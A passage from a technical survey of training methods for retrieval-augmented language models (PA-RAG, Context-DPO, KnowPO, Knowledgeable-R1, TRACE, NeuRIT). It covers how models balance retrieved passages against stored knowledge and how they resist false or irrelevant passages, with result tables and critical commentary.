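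On ASQA, instruction tuning raised Llama-2-7B's citation recall, which measures how far the cited passages support the reply, from 20.5% to 75.7%, and the three preference stages added only two more points. The preference stages did more for exact match, adding 8.2 points after instruction tuning had added 2.4. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for search systems from Baidu, has a section on the method.

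### The order of the stages

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B with the stages in different orders, and with imitation of the preferred answers instead of DPO. The table gives exact match in percent. Each row starts from the instruction-tuned model and omits the citation stage. The training questions did not include any from TriviaQA.

| Further training | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
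|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 42.76 | 54.59 | 68.51 |
| DPO, completeness | 43.95 | 47.75 | 60.11 | 71.61 |
| DPO, robustness | 25.91 | 32.23 | 52.52 | 37.52 |
| DPO, both mixed together | 33.72 | 37.84 | 61.43 | 45.66 |
| DPO, robustness then completeness | 44.74 | 47.09 | 61.78 | 71.28 |
| DPO, completeness then robustness | 46.37 | 48.03 | 62.99 | 72.36 |
| Imitation, completeness | 38.93 | 43.69 | 54.84 | 69.10 |
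| Imitation, completeness then robustness | 32.17 | 37.02 | 47.01 | 62.56 |

Robustness training alone lowered exact match from the untuned model's 37.98% to 25.91% on ASQA, and from 68.51% to 37.52% on TriviaQA. After completeness training, training on the same robustness pairs raised the scores to 46.37% and 72.36%.

Wu and colleagues think that a model without the completeness stage can't tell that it should ignore only the irrelevant passages, so it ignores most passages. On this view, rejecting noise is an advanced skill that depends on the basic skill of using passages. Their only evidence is the accuracy figures, and one of these doesn't fit well. A model that neglected most of its passages should do badly everywhere, yet the loss on Natural Questions was only two points. Natural Questions supplied 12,080 of the 13,399 robustness pairs, so the model may instead have learned something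 narrow that worked on familiar questions and hurt it on others. Adding completeness training afterwards brought the model to within two points of the best order on every set, so including the stage matters much more than putting it first.

The last two rows compare DPO with imitation. Imitating the preferred answers from the completeness stage added less than a point, probably because ChatGPT had written them in the same way as the instruction data, so the model had little left to learn. Then imitating the robustness answers lowered scores by 6.5 to 7.8 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which the second stage partly overwrote what the model had learned in the first. If so, the result is evidence against sequential imitation but not against imitating a mixture, which this experiment did not try and which RetRobust and Schumacher and colleagues used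 successfully.

### Following the document even when it is false

Unlike PA-RAG, which doesn't train on false passages, *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains almost entirely on them, on the policy that a model should always answer as the document does. It uses preference pairs, whereas the earlier KAFT taught models to follow altered passages by imitation.

The team built a question set called ConFiQA for this. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, about subjects of the most visited Wikipedia pages, so that models would probably know them. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each fact, and the researchers replaced the key name with another of the same type. One part of ConFiQA asks about a single altered fact. The second asks questions that chain two to four facts, one of them altered. The third also chains facts, but all of them are altered. In one example from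 the third part, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American citizen and Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer gives the reasoning that leads to Komšić, while the rejected one, which Bi and colleagues call stubborn, gives Charles III.

The table shows how often each model gave the altered answer to single-fact questions without also mentioning the true one. The reworded prompt presented the passage as someone's opinion and told the model to follow it.

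| | Untuned | Reworded prompt | Imitation of the preferred answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Context-DPO performed best by a wide margin, and imitation barely changed any model. Bi and colleagues conclude that imitation fails to generalise the aim of following the context. But imitation made KAFT's models far more controllable, so its weak result here may be due more to how this baseline was set up than to imitation itself. For three of the four models, changing the prompt, without any training, achieved a good part of Context-DPO's effect.

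*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) later retested Context-DPO and found that it doesn't work on every model. On the same single-fact questions, it raised the share of exactly matching answers from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the share for Qwen3-8B went from 64.2% to 63.9%. Qwen3-8B's scores on four other tests moved by 0.2 points or less. The training seems to have left that model almost unchanged, and the paper doesn't explain why.

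Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and scores changed by no more than about a point on average. TruthfulQA questions come without passages, however, so the test can't detect the obvious drawback, that the model now repeats false documents more readily. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, gave the altered answer only 12.1% of the time. Bi and colleagues count this as a serious failing, but someone who wanted to know who Britain's head of state is would not, because the altered answer is false.

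### KnowPO: follow relevant passages, otherwise use memory

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from a Peking University team separate from RAFT's, also covers the case where no passage helps. It aims to make the model follow a passage that answers the question, whether the passage is true or false, and give its own earlier answer when every passage is irrelevant. KAFT has the same two goals, but KnowPO adds examples of failure.

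Each prompt contains four passages. If the prompt contains the answer, one passage supplies it, another is on the same topic, and two are on other topics. Otherwise, two passages are on the topic and two are not. Training starts with imitation and continues with DPO on three kinds of preference pairs. The team illustrates these pairs with a question about the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, to which the model's memorized answer is Joe Biden.

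- If a passage reports that Kamala Harris has become the presumed nominee, "Harris" is the preferred answer. "Biden" is rejected for ignoring the context.
- With the same passage, "Mark Kelly" is also a rejected answer. The passage mentions him only as a possible running mate.
- If the only passage on the topic is about the 1968 election, "Biden" is preferred, and "Hubert Humphrey", the nominee that year, is rejected.

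The table shows how the model did on test questions built the same way: how often it gave the passage's answer when the passage contained one, and how often it repeated its earlier answer when the passage did not.

| | Baichuan2-7B, follows relevant passage | Baichuan2-7B, keeps own answer | Llama-2-13B, follows relevant passage | Llama-2-13B, keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
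| KAFT | 58.8 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| KnowPO, imitation only | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| KnowPO, DPO only | 69.4 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 42.9 |
| KnowPO, both | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |

On Baichuan2-7B, training with rejected answers raised adherence by 9.6 points over imitation alone. On Llama-2-13B, it raised adherence by only 0.2 points and robustness by 1.8. KnowPO already had much of its lead over KAFT after imitation alone, so that part of the lead probably comes from its more realistic four-passage prompts. Robustness stayed low throughout, and even the best model kept its own answer less than half the time when the passages were irrelevant.

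The experiments also show that DPO can teach a model to prefer answers for their length. The model's own answers tended to be longer than those from the passages. When the team left the lengths as they were, Baichuan2-7B learned to prefer long answers, and therefore its own. It followed relevant passages only 54.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% when all answers were padded into a common format. Using a larger share of pairs that penalize ignoring the context made the model follow passages more but resist noise less, and a smaller share had the opposite effect.

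Training on invented passages could also plant falsehoods in a model's memory. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked the trained models the training questions without passages, Baichuan2-7B gave the conflicting answer 4.7% of the time and Llama-2-13B 4.3%. The team calls this virtually no retention, but the starting rate must have been close to zero, because the conflicting answers were chosen to differ from what each model had said before. The DPO stage raised the rate by about a percentage point. The final rates are small, though higher than the 0.7% for KAFT's largest model. Some of the conflicting answers were true, so not everything the models retained was false.

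### Rewarding whichever source is right

Context-DPO and KnowPO fix the policy for a false but relevant passage in advance, and the policy is to follow it. Two newer methods train the model toward the true answer and leave it to work out which source to use. The earlier of them, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) builds it on GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, a common way to train models to reason. In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores each one for correctness, and each answer gets an advantage,

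A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is its score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

This breaks down when a false passage is in the prompt. Nearly all the answers in the group may repeat the falsehood. They then all score zero, none stands out, and training has nothing to push towards. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore works with three groups of answers:

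- The model answers the question with no passage, and training improves its memory.
- It answers with the passages, and training improves its reading.
- A program takes the answers from the no-passage group and works out how likely the model would be to write the same words with the passages present. The model writes nothing new here. Training can then raise that probability.

The last two groups share one pool for computing advantages. Suppose four answers written with a false passage are all wrong, while three of the four answers from memory are right. The pool's mean score is 3/8 and its standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct memory answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer gets −0.77. The model becomes more likely to give its remembered answer when the false passage is in its context. If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the same calculation makes the model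 more likely to follow the passage.

Because passages help more often than they hurt, answers from memory would lose most of these comparisons, and training would gradually suppress them. To prevent this, the method multiplies their negative advantages by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. In a run on ConFiQA, the factor fell from 0.23 to its minimum of 0.01 within eight steps, after which wrong answers from memory were barely penalized. Turning off the adjustment cut accuracy from 79.6% to 52.2% on questions where memory was right and the passage wrong.

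TRACE, the method of *Parameters vs. Context*, returns to supervised training but collects its wrong answers from arguments between models. The model to be trained, such as Qwen2.5-7B, answers a question with its passages. A stronger critic, Qwen3-32B, looks for errors, and a third model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. Each training example then gets a label. "Internal" means that memory was right and the passages unreliable, "external" means the reverse, and "both" means that either source would do. TRACE drops questions that neither source can answer. For a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong candidate y⁻ from the debate, the main loss is

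L = w × [ −mean log P(y⁺ₜ) − λ × mean log(1 − P(y⁻ₜ)) ],

where t runs over the tokens of each answer, w is a weight that depends on the example's label and type, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong token with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3 before weighting, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs only 0.1, so the penalty falls mainly on mistakes the model is about to make. Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model, and it always rewards raising the correct answer.

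Such training can cause models to start the right answer and stop too soon. One model wrote "Consor" where the answer was "Consort of the United Kingdom". TRACE also corrects this fault by giving later tokens of an answer more weight and penalising an early end.

### Results with true and false passages

Both methods train and test on ConFiQA, but they count the true answer as correct, whereas Bi and colleagues counted the answer in the altered passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. The contradictory passages include a true and a false version, and the HotpotQA prompts mix useful passages with distractors.

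| | One fact, true passage | One fact, false passage | Chain, true passages | Chain, one fact false | Contradictory passages | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 31.7 | 32.3 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 20.9 |
| Untuned | 74.4 | 11.3 | 65.7 | 13.5 | 59.5 | 20.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 72.0 | 24.9 | 68.5 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 80.0 | 26.0 | 77.6 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 27.9 |
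| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 | 29.4 | 75.1 | 43.9 | 76.3 | 31.5 |
| TRACE | 86.9 | 37.5 | 90.9 | 47.6 | 90.6 | 29.3 |

False passages cut the untuned model's accuracy to about a third of its no-passage level on single-fact questions, and to about half on questions that chain several facts. Knowledgeable-R1 recovered most of the loss on single-fact questions and more than all of it on chained ones. On chained questions, it scored 43.9% with a false passage and only 36.7% with no passages, because only one link in the chain was false and the other passages still helped. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B could already answer unaided, Knowledgeable-R1 kept the right answer against false passages 66% to 90% of the time, compared with 20% to 32% for the untuned model.

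According to the paper's abstract, Knowledgeable-R1 loses nothing when the passages are accurate, but on the chains it scores 2.5 points below GRPO in that case. It scores 17.0 points above GRPO when a passage is false, so it comes out ahead overall only if more than about 13% of prompts contain a false passage. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation for about 1% of queries, and at that rate GRPO would score about 2.3 points higher. TRACE beats both models whether or not a passage is false.

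How much Knowledgeable-R1 resists false passages also depends on how many it trains on. The researchers repeated the chain experiment with fewer:

| Share of training examples with a false passage | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| 25% | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 1% | 14.3 | 17.3 |

They take the small lead at 1% as evidence that the model learns to tell reliable context from unreliable context, rather than learning only how often its training data is false. But most of the resistance disappears when false passages become rare, which is evidence against this. An operator who wants strong resistance has to make falsehoods much more common in training than they are in most search results.

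TRACE's large lead needs qualification too. Its comparison figures for the other methods are identical to those in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, so they seem to come from that paper and not from new runs under the same conditions. The debates also contribute less to the gain than the method's design suggests. Across the six ConFiQA tests, TRACE averages 65.5% and Knowledgeable-R1 57.0%. TRACE still averages 62.8% without debates, and 61.4% without the correction for answers that stop too soon. On HotpotQA, it does worse than Knowledgeable-R1, and with Llama-3.1-8B it scores below even plain GRPO, at 31.2% against 34.8%. The team concludes that TRACE suits open contradictions better than prompts where the model must combine scattered passages to answer.

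### Telling which source is reliable

A model that chooses the more reliable source has to judge, with no outside help, whether a passage's answer is true, while a model that always follows the document only has to recognise whether the passage answers the question. Knowledgeable-R1 does have some cue for judging this. On chains in which every fact was altered, it kept a correct memory against false passages 80% of the time, and on the matching questions with true passages it corrected a wrong memory 69% of the time. If a model followed its passages at a fixed rate regardless of their content, the two figures would add up to about 100%, so it couldn't score highly on both.

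The most likely cue is the model's confidence in its own memory. A model that relied on its memory when confident and on the passage otherwise would produce this pattern without judging the passage. This rule works well on ConFiQA because the questions concern famous subjects, about which the models' confident memories are usually right. KnowPO's training works against this rule. Before training, Baichuan2-7B was less likely to follow a passage the more confident it was in its own answer, and afterwards this link was much weaker.

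A model's confidence in its memory is a poor guide when that memory is out of date. In KnowPO's own example, the model remembered Biden as the candidate, but the passage reported a real change. Similarly, if The Oberoi Group moved its head office to Mumbai, a true report of the move would contradict the same strong memory as the false passage in the eight cases, so a model trained to resist one will tend to resist the other. To reduce this risk, Knowledgeable-R1 adds an extra term to the advantage of answers based on the passages. This favors the passage when both sources are right, but it doesn't resolve cases where they conflict.

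*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* shows that a simple classifier can detect from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading, whether a statement agrees or conflicts with the model's memory. It can't determine whether the statement or the memory is right. ProbeRAG, the system built on this finding, increases the model's attention to the conflicting passage, but one could as easily use the same signal to reduce it.

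In ConFiQA, the researchers swapped a name in a true description, so a text that calls Bobby Moore an American may still contain details that fit only an Englishman. A model trained on thousands of such texts could learn to spot the mismatch, which would inflate its scores on test passages made the same way. An outdated company page or a careful forgery would not contain this kind of mismatch. People usually judge a document partly by who published it and when, but GPT-4 wrote ConFiQA's passages, so neither Knowledgeable-R1 nor TRACE could learn to do this from them.

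## What the mixture changes inside the model

In many experiments so far, models that got better at reading retrieved passages got worse at recalling facts from memory, or the reverse. The usual explanation is that the two skills compete during training, because once one skill has lowered the error, little error remains to train the other.

### Competition between reading and memorising

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose a language model blends two predictions, one from reading the prompt and one from memory. Let c and m be the probabilities that these give to the correct answer, and let g, between 0 and 1, be the model's context reliance. The blended probability is

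p = g × c + (1 − g) × m,

and training lowers −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − g)/p, so the pressure to store the fact shrinks as the model relies more on its context. Take the Oberoi question with the Delhi passage in the prompt, and let c = 0.95, m = 0.01 and g = 0.9. Then p is 0.856 and the pressure on memory is 0.12. Without the passage, the model has only its memory, and the pressure is 1/0.01 = 100, more than 800 times as strong.

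The slope of the loss with respect to g is −(c − m)/p. Training therefore raises context reliance when reading gives the correct answer a higher probability than memory does, and lowers it when memory does better. Real models don't contain two separate predictors with an adjustable weight between them, but the sign of c − m explains most of the findings below, including some that seem to contradict each other.

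### Training with zero, four or eight relevant documents

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, from a team at Johns Hopkins University, tests the trade-off most directly. The team took multiple-choice questions on law, health, economics and psychology from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and held back a fifth for testing. For each question, a Gemini model wrote eight one-sentence documents that support the correct answer and eight that steer the reader towards a wrong one. Each training prompt held eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were relevant. The rest came from another subject, so a psychology question might come with sentences about price leadership among firms.

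The team used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the smallest and largest models over the four subjects.

| Trained on | 0.6B, no documents | 0.6B, supporting | 0.6B, misleading | 14B, no documents | 14B, supporting | 14B, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 23.4 | 60.7 | 15.3 | 63.5 | 85.4 | 36.9 |
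| Questions without documents | 32.3 | 49.7 | 26.9 | 64.1 | 86.6 | 43.4 |
| 0 relevant of 8 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 25.6 | 64.7 | 86.3 | 43.0 |
| 4 relevant of 8 | 26.1 | 72.9 | 11.0 | 62.3 | 89.8 | 30.2 |
| 8 relevant of 8 | 23.2 | 73.8 | 8.9 | 58.4 | 89.8 | 28.5 |

Increasing the number of relevant training documents from zero to eight raised the 14B model's accuracy by 3.5 points when the test documents supported the answer, but lowered it by 6.3 points without documents and by 14.5 points with misleading ones. The sizes in between followed the same pattern, although the 8B model's 1.7-point loss without documents was not statistically significant.

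The team tested all the models with eight irrelevant documents in the prompt, to check whether a model trained with eight documents in every prompt does badly without them only because the prompt looks unfamiliar. The gap remained. At 14B, the model trained on relevant documents scored 58.2% and the one trained on irrelevant documents scored 65.7%.

This check is also the closest the study comes to testing failed retrieval, so it can be used to estimate how often retrieval must succeed for the training to help. At 14B, training on eight relevant documents instead of none gains 3.5 points when retrieval succeeds and loses 7.5 when it fails, so it helps on average only if retrieval succeeds more than about 68% of the time. The 0.6B model gains 26.1 points and loses 6.0, so its break-even rate is 19%. A very small model has much room to improve at reading documents and little stored knowledge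 to lose. Both rates assume that successful retrieval returns documents as helpful as the ones Gemini wrote for each question, which few search systems do.

Averaged over the five sizes, training with four relevant documents improved reading by about 10.5 points, as much as training with eight, and the loss with irrelevant test documents was 3.1 points instead of 5.7. Distractors beside the golden passages therefore roughly halved the damage to recall without hurting reading, though they did little against misleading documents. But every prompt in both conditions supported the answer, so the golden fraction P was always 100%. The team did not try a RAFT-style mixture, with golden passages in some prompts and none in others, the kind that let Schumacher and colleagues' Llama-3-8B keep both skills.

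After training on eight relevant documents, the 14B model scored 5.1 points below its untuned level when tested without documents. The test questions were new to every version of the model, so none could have memorised the answers in training. The tuned model probably still held most of what it had known but had become worse at recalling it. Park and colleagues' experiments with invented news show a related problem, the failure to store new facts.

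### How little the weights need to store

The Johns Hopkins team also proved a result about the least a model must store. Let τ be the task, meaning the facts or rules behind the training data, and let W be the trained weights. The mutual information I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W) measures, in bits, how much the weights reveal about the task. Now define I_short(ρ) as the smallest amount of such information with which any model can keep its average error at or below ρ, given a short context, and I_long(ρ) as the same quantity for a longer context that contains the short one. Then, for every ρ,

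I_long(ρ) ≤ I_short(ρ).

A model with the long context can ignore the extra text and do exactly what the short-context model does, with the same weights. Every solution available with the short context is therefore also available with the long one, so the minimum with the long context can't be higher than the minimum with the short one.

If a manual consists of 100 independent yes-or-no facts, a model must store 100 bits in its weights to answer every question correctly without passages. If the prompt always includes the right passage, the model needs to store none, since a general ability to read is not information about this manual. If the trainer withholds the passage for a fixed set of 20 questions, as RAFT does, the model can answer every training question correctly by storing only 20 bits, leaving the other 80 facts unstored. Paraphrase PA-RAG tries to avoid this conditional memorisation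 bias.

The theorem shows that a model could store less when contexts are longer, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models do. It describes the best possible model, and training may find a quite different one. A model that memorises all 100 facts is consistent with the theorem. The minimum may also stay the same as the context grows. The theorem compares long contexts with short ones, whereas the fine-tuning experiment kept the number of documents fixed and changed their relevance.

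The team trained tiny models, with at most 7.5 million weights, on four kinds of puzzle, with solved examples in the prompt. Adding examples did not always make the models depend on them more. The models' dependence grew on puzzles with strings of bits or letters, so examples following a wrong rule did more and more harm. On digit-by-digit arithmetic, the number of examples made no difference, and on a simple shift cipher it mattered only at the longest context. The average size of the training gradients fell with more examples only on the bit and letter puzzles, which the team takes as a sign that copying the rule from the examples was the easier solution there.

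The team saw similar effects when it trained models of up to 750 million weights from scratch on long books. Scores on general language and knowledge tests, taken without added context, peaked when the models trained on stretches of about 2,000 tokens and declined with longer ones. The team repeated one test, which measured how well the models predict text, using models trained on long stretches stitched together from unrelated 512-token pieces. Both the gain and the decline disappeared, so the useful information in the longer context caused them, not its length.

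### From feed-forward layers to attention

Language models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers can carry information from a passage to the answer. Feed-forward layers process one position at a time, and earlier research links them to stored facts. If useful documents train a model to rely more on the passage, more of the learning should happen in the attention layers.

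The Johns Hopkins team compared the gradients, which measure how strongly training pushes on the weights, in the feed-forward and attention layers. With eight relevant documents in the prompt, the ratio of feed-forward to attention gradients was lower than in training without documents for all 20 combinations of model and subject, and 19 of the differences were significant.

A strong push does not always change behaviour much, so the team also trained only one kind of layer at a time, with eight relevant documents in both cases. The table shows the score of the models with trained attention layers minus the score of those with trained feed-forward layers, in points.

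| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Training the attention layers made the models better at reading documents and easier to mislead. The evidence that feed-forward layers protect memory is weaker, since the differences without documents are small and only the 4B model's is significant. Still, the choice of which layers to train seems to shift the balance between reading and recall even when the training examples stay the same. This matters for LoRA users, who make that choice even if they don't think about it. Tan and colleagues' finding that LoRA additions to attention layers store less than equally large additions to other layers is consistent with this shift.

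### Tuning on the same instructions with and without context

The same trade-off appears in instruction tuning, the broader training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 29,000 examples, once with relevant text attached as context and once without. When the test questions came with context, the models tuned with context scored 3.8 to 6.3 points higher on average over 11 question sets than those tuned without it. They did worse when the questions came alone.

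Lee and colleagues examined the Llama-3.1 models as they answered Natural Questions. The context received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6% of the words produced by the model tuned with context, and for 23.6% of those produced by the model tuned without it. Lee and colleagues also compared each model's hidden states with and without the passage, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.55 for the model tuned with context and 0.83 for the other, so the passage changed the first model's computations much more. A distractor might also disturb that model more, so a larger change is not necessarily better.

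Their most useful experiment for the competition account used altered facts that contradicted what the models already knew. As the toy model predicts, models tuned on these facts without context memorised them more strongly and forgot more of their old knowledge than models tuned with the facts in the context.

For a single model that must answer both from context and from memory, training on an even split of examples with and without context gave the most balanced results. Switching between two separate models worked better, but the switch only checked whether the prompt contained context. Prompts in a retrieval system nearly always contain context, so this switch would send failed retrievals to the model that is worse at answering from memory.

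### When passages in training weaken reading

In the cases so far, training with passages strengthened models' reading of them. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this effect reverses. During instruction tuning on several popular datasets, models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families at first relied more on the context, then began to rely on it less fairly early in training. Their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, so a trainer watching those scores would not have noticed the change.

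Goyal and colleagues found that the decline persisted when they removed any overlap between the facts in the training and test data, so the models were not just repeating facts from the tuning set. It also persisted when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that come with context, so a shortage of passages in the training data was not the cause either.

They traced the decline to examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. Early in training, the examples whose answers the model can find only in the context have the highest loss, and they drive attention towards the context. Once the model handles these well, it can still reduce its loss on the familiar examples by using what it learned in pre-training, which shifts attention away from the context again.

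In RAFT and related methods, the golden fraction P measures how many prompts contain the answer, but not how many contain an answer the model doesn't already know. At the same value of P, golden passages about a new company manual probably strengthen the model's reading of passages, while golden passages about famous people may weaken it. RetRobust's design may cause this problem, because its first step keeps only questions that a large model can answer without a passage.

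Goyal and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. The first remedy, adding questions whose passages contain altered names, made models follow the context more on similar questions but not on other kinds of conflict. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes the same remedy in ProbeRAG, which adds altered passages from ConFiQA to the fine-tuning data. The second remedy was to update only the query and key matrices, the parts of the attention layers that determine where attention goes. This improved context reliance on some tasks but could lower benchmark scores.

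Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related loss in a task without any conflict. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight models they tested did worse after instruction tuning. Errors fell when they removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the hidden sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it. So the models could still find the sentence but had learned to give less attention to text marked as the user's.

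Wang and colleagues suspected the same kind of example as Goyal and colleagues. By their attention-based measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended on what the user had written. They added a marker to these dependent examples in training, and then to every test question. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on ShareGPT, the marker raised its score on the hidden-sentence test from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its score on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.5 to 5.7. On SQuAD, a reading test, the marker helped in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

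### Which source is easier

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models followed passages contradicting known facts more often after instruction tuning. The share of cases rose from 5% to 78% for Pythia-6.9B and from 39% to 72% for Olmo-7B. Despite the apparent conflict, these results may be compatible with Goyal and colleagues' curves, which rise before they fall, because Kim and colleagues measured only the two ends. Reliance that climbs steeply and then slips back part of the way would fit both results, especially in a model that starts as low as Pythia, but two measurements can't show whether that happened.

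Kim and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, so they could control every property of the text. The models learned only to recall a person's details when each document stated them once. If documents repeated the details in different words, the models also learned to read them from the context, and they learned this before recall. When a passage contradicted a fact these models had memorized, they followed the passage, however well they had learned the fact.

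When 1% of the details in the first mention were falsified, the models came to rely on memory instead of the passage as training continued. Copying from such text is right at most 99% of the time, so memory becomes the better source once it is more accurate than that. But the models also became worse at using answers in the prompt, scoring 31.5% on questions about people they had never seen. When some people appeared in the documents far more often than others, the score was 84.0%, because the models still had to look up the rare people during training. These models relied on memory for the people they had seen most and on the passage for the rest.

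This may explain why so few false passages sufficed here, when Knowledgeable-R1 had shown little resistance to them after training with 1%. Kim and colleagues' models knew their facts almost perfectly, but Qwen2.5-7B answered only about 30% of ConFiQA's questions from memory. When false passages are rare, Qwen is still far more likely to be right if it follows the passage.

Both findings follow from the sign of c − m. For each kind of training example, the question is whether reading or memory gives the target answer the higher probability:

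| Training example | Easier source | Habit it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Golden passage, answer new to the model | Context | Reading |
| Golden passage, answer already known | Either, and increasingly memory | Less reliance on the context |
| No passage | Memory | Recall, or guessing if the fact is unknown |
| Distractors only, correct answer as target | Memory | Recall and ignoring passages |
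| False passage, false answer as target | Context | Following documents |
| False passage, true answer as target | Memory | Resisting documents |

A mixture's overall effect depends on how often each kind of example appears and how badly the model does on it. The same dataset can affect two models differently because a larger model already knows more of the answers (second row).

A model's memory is also more dependable for some facts than for others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes between how often a fact appeared in training, estimated from Wikipedia page views, and how consistently the sources stated it, estimated from how rarely editors change the entry. The name of a country's prime minister, for example, can appear often in training but vary between sources.

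### Neurons for relevant and irrelevant passages

If training teaches a model when to use retrieved passages, something inside the model should respond differently to useful and useless ones. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes one candidate, a direction in the hidden states that shifts a model between copying from the context and recalling from memory. The researchers found it by comparing relevant with irrelevant contexts, and it worked across 27 kinds of factual relation. Pushing a model towards copying was easier than pushing it towards recall, plausibly because copying is a general operation, while recall works only if the model has stored the fact.

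In *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues estimated how much each neuron in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct contributed to its answers to about 400 HotpotQA questions, both with a relevant document in the prompt and with an irrelevant one. They identified 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists, so mostly the same neurons handle useful and useless passages. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They found that when models stop learning from their context late in training, they settle on a hybrid strategy that uses both the context and information stored in their weights.

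Lee, Kim and colleagues kept 100 neurons specific to relevant documents, 100 specific to irrelevant ones and 30 shared, all drawn from the most frequent candidates. The first group was concentrated around the middle of the network, and the other two in layers 29 to 31, close to the output. Their method, NeuRIT, first trains the neurons for irrelevant documents to make the model end its reply at once when no passage helps. It then trains all three groups, plus the three layers with the most irrelevant-document and shared neurons, to make the model summarise only the relevant parts of the passages.

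The table compares accuracy, in percent, when the retrieved passages contained the answer and when they did not. All rows use the same Llama-3 model.

| | Natural Questions, present | Natural Questions, absent | HotpotQA, present | HotpotQA, absent | SciQ, present | SciQ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 79.2 | 20.4 | 73.2 | 15.2 | 71.1 | 17.5 |
| Preference PA-RAG | 86.4 | 20.3 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 12.8 |
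| NeuRIT | 86.7 | 25.8 | 81.8 | 18.5 | 82.5 | 20.4 |

Preference PA-RAG is much better than the untuned model at reading retrieved passages, but on two of the three sets it is worse at falling back on memory. This is to be expected, since its training prompts always contain a golden passage. NeuRIT improved both abilities.

The individual neurons contributed little to that gain. NeuRIT averaged 68.5% over five question sets. Leaving out the separate neuron updates in the second stage lowered the average by only 0.3 points, while leaving out the three layers lowered it by 6.7. When the researchers used random neurons to choose the layers, the average fell to 63.7%, so the choice of layers matters. But they did not compare NeuRIT with simply training the last three or four layers, which would cover almost the same part of the network without a search for neurons.

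### Relevance or surface cues

None of this shows that a model judges whether a passage answers the question. The irrelevant documents in the neuron search had a relevance score of zero, so they probably shared few words with the question. Neurons that separate them from top-ranked documents may be detecting the topic or shared wording. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the irrelevant documents came from a different subject. Even the number of passages can be a cue, as in RAFT's June formulas.

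A convincing test would start with pairs of passages that differ only in whether they contain the answer. For the Oberoi question, both passages could describe the group, its founder and its hotels at the same length and in the same style, but only one would give the location of the head office. If an internal signal separates such pairs, researchers could check it on kinds of distractor that weren't used to find it, such as Amiraz and colleagues' modal passages. They would also need to change the signal directly and see whether the model's answers change, because the model may contain the information without using it.

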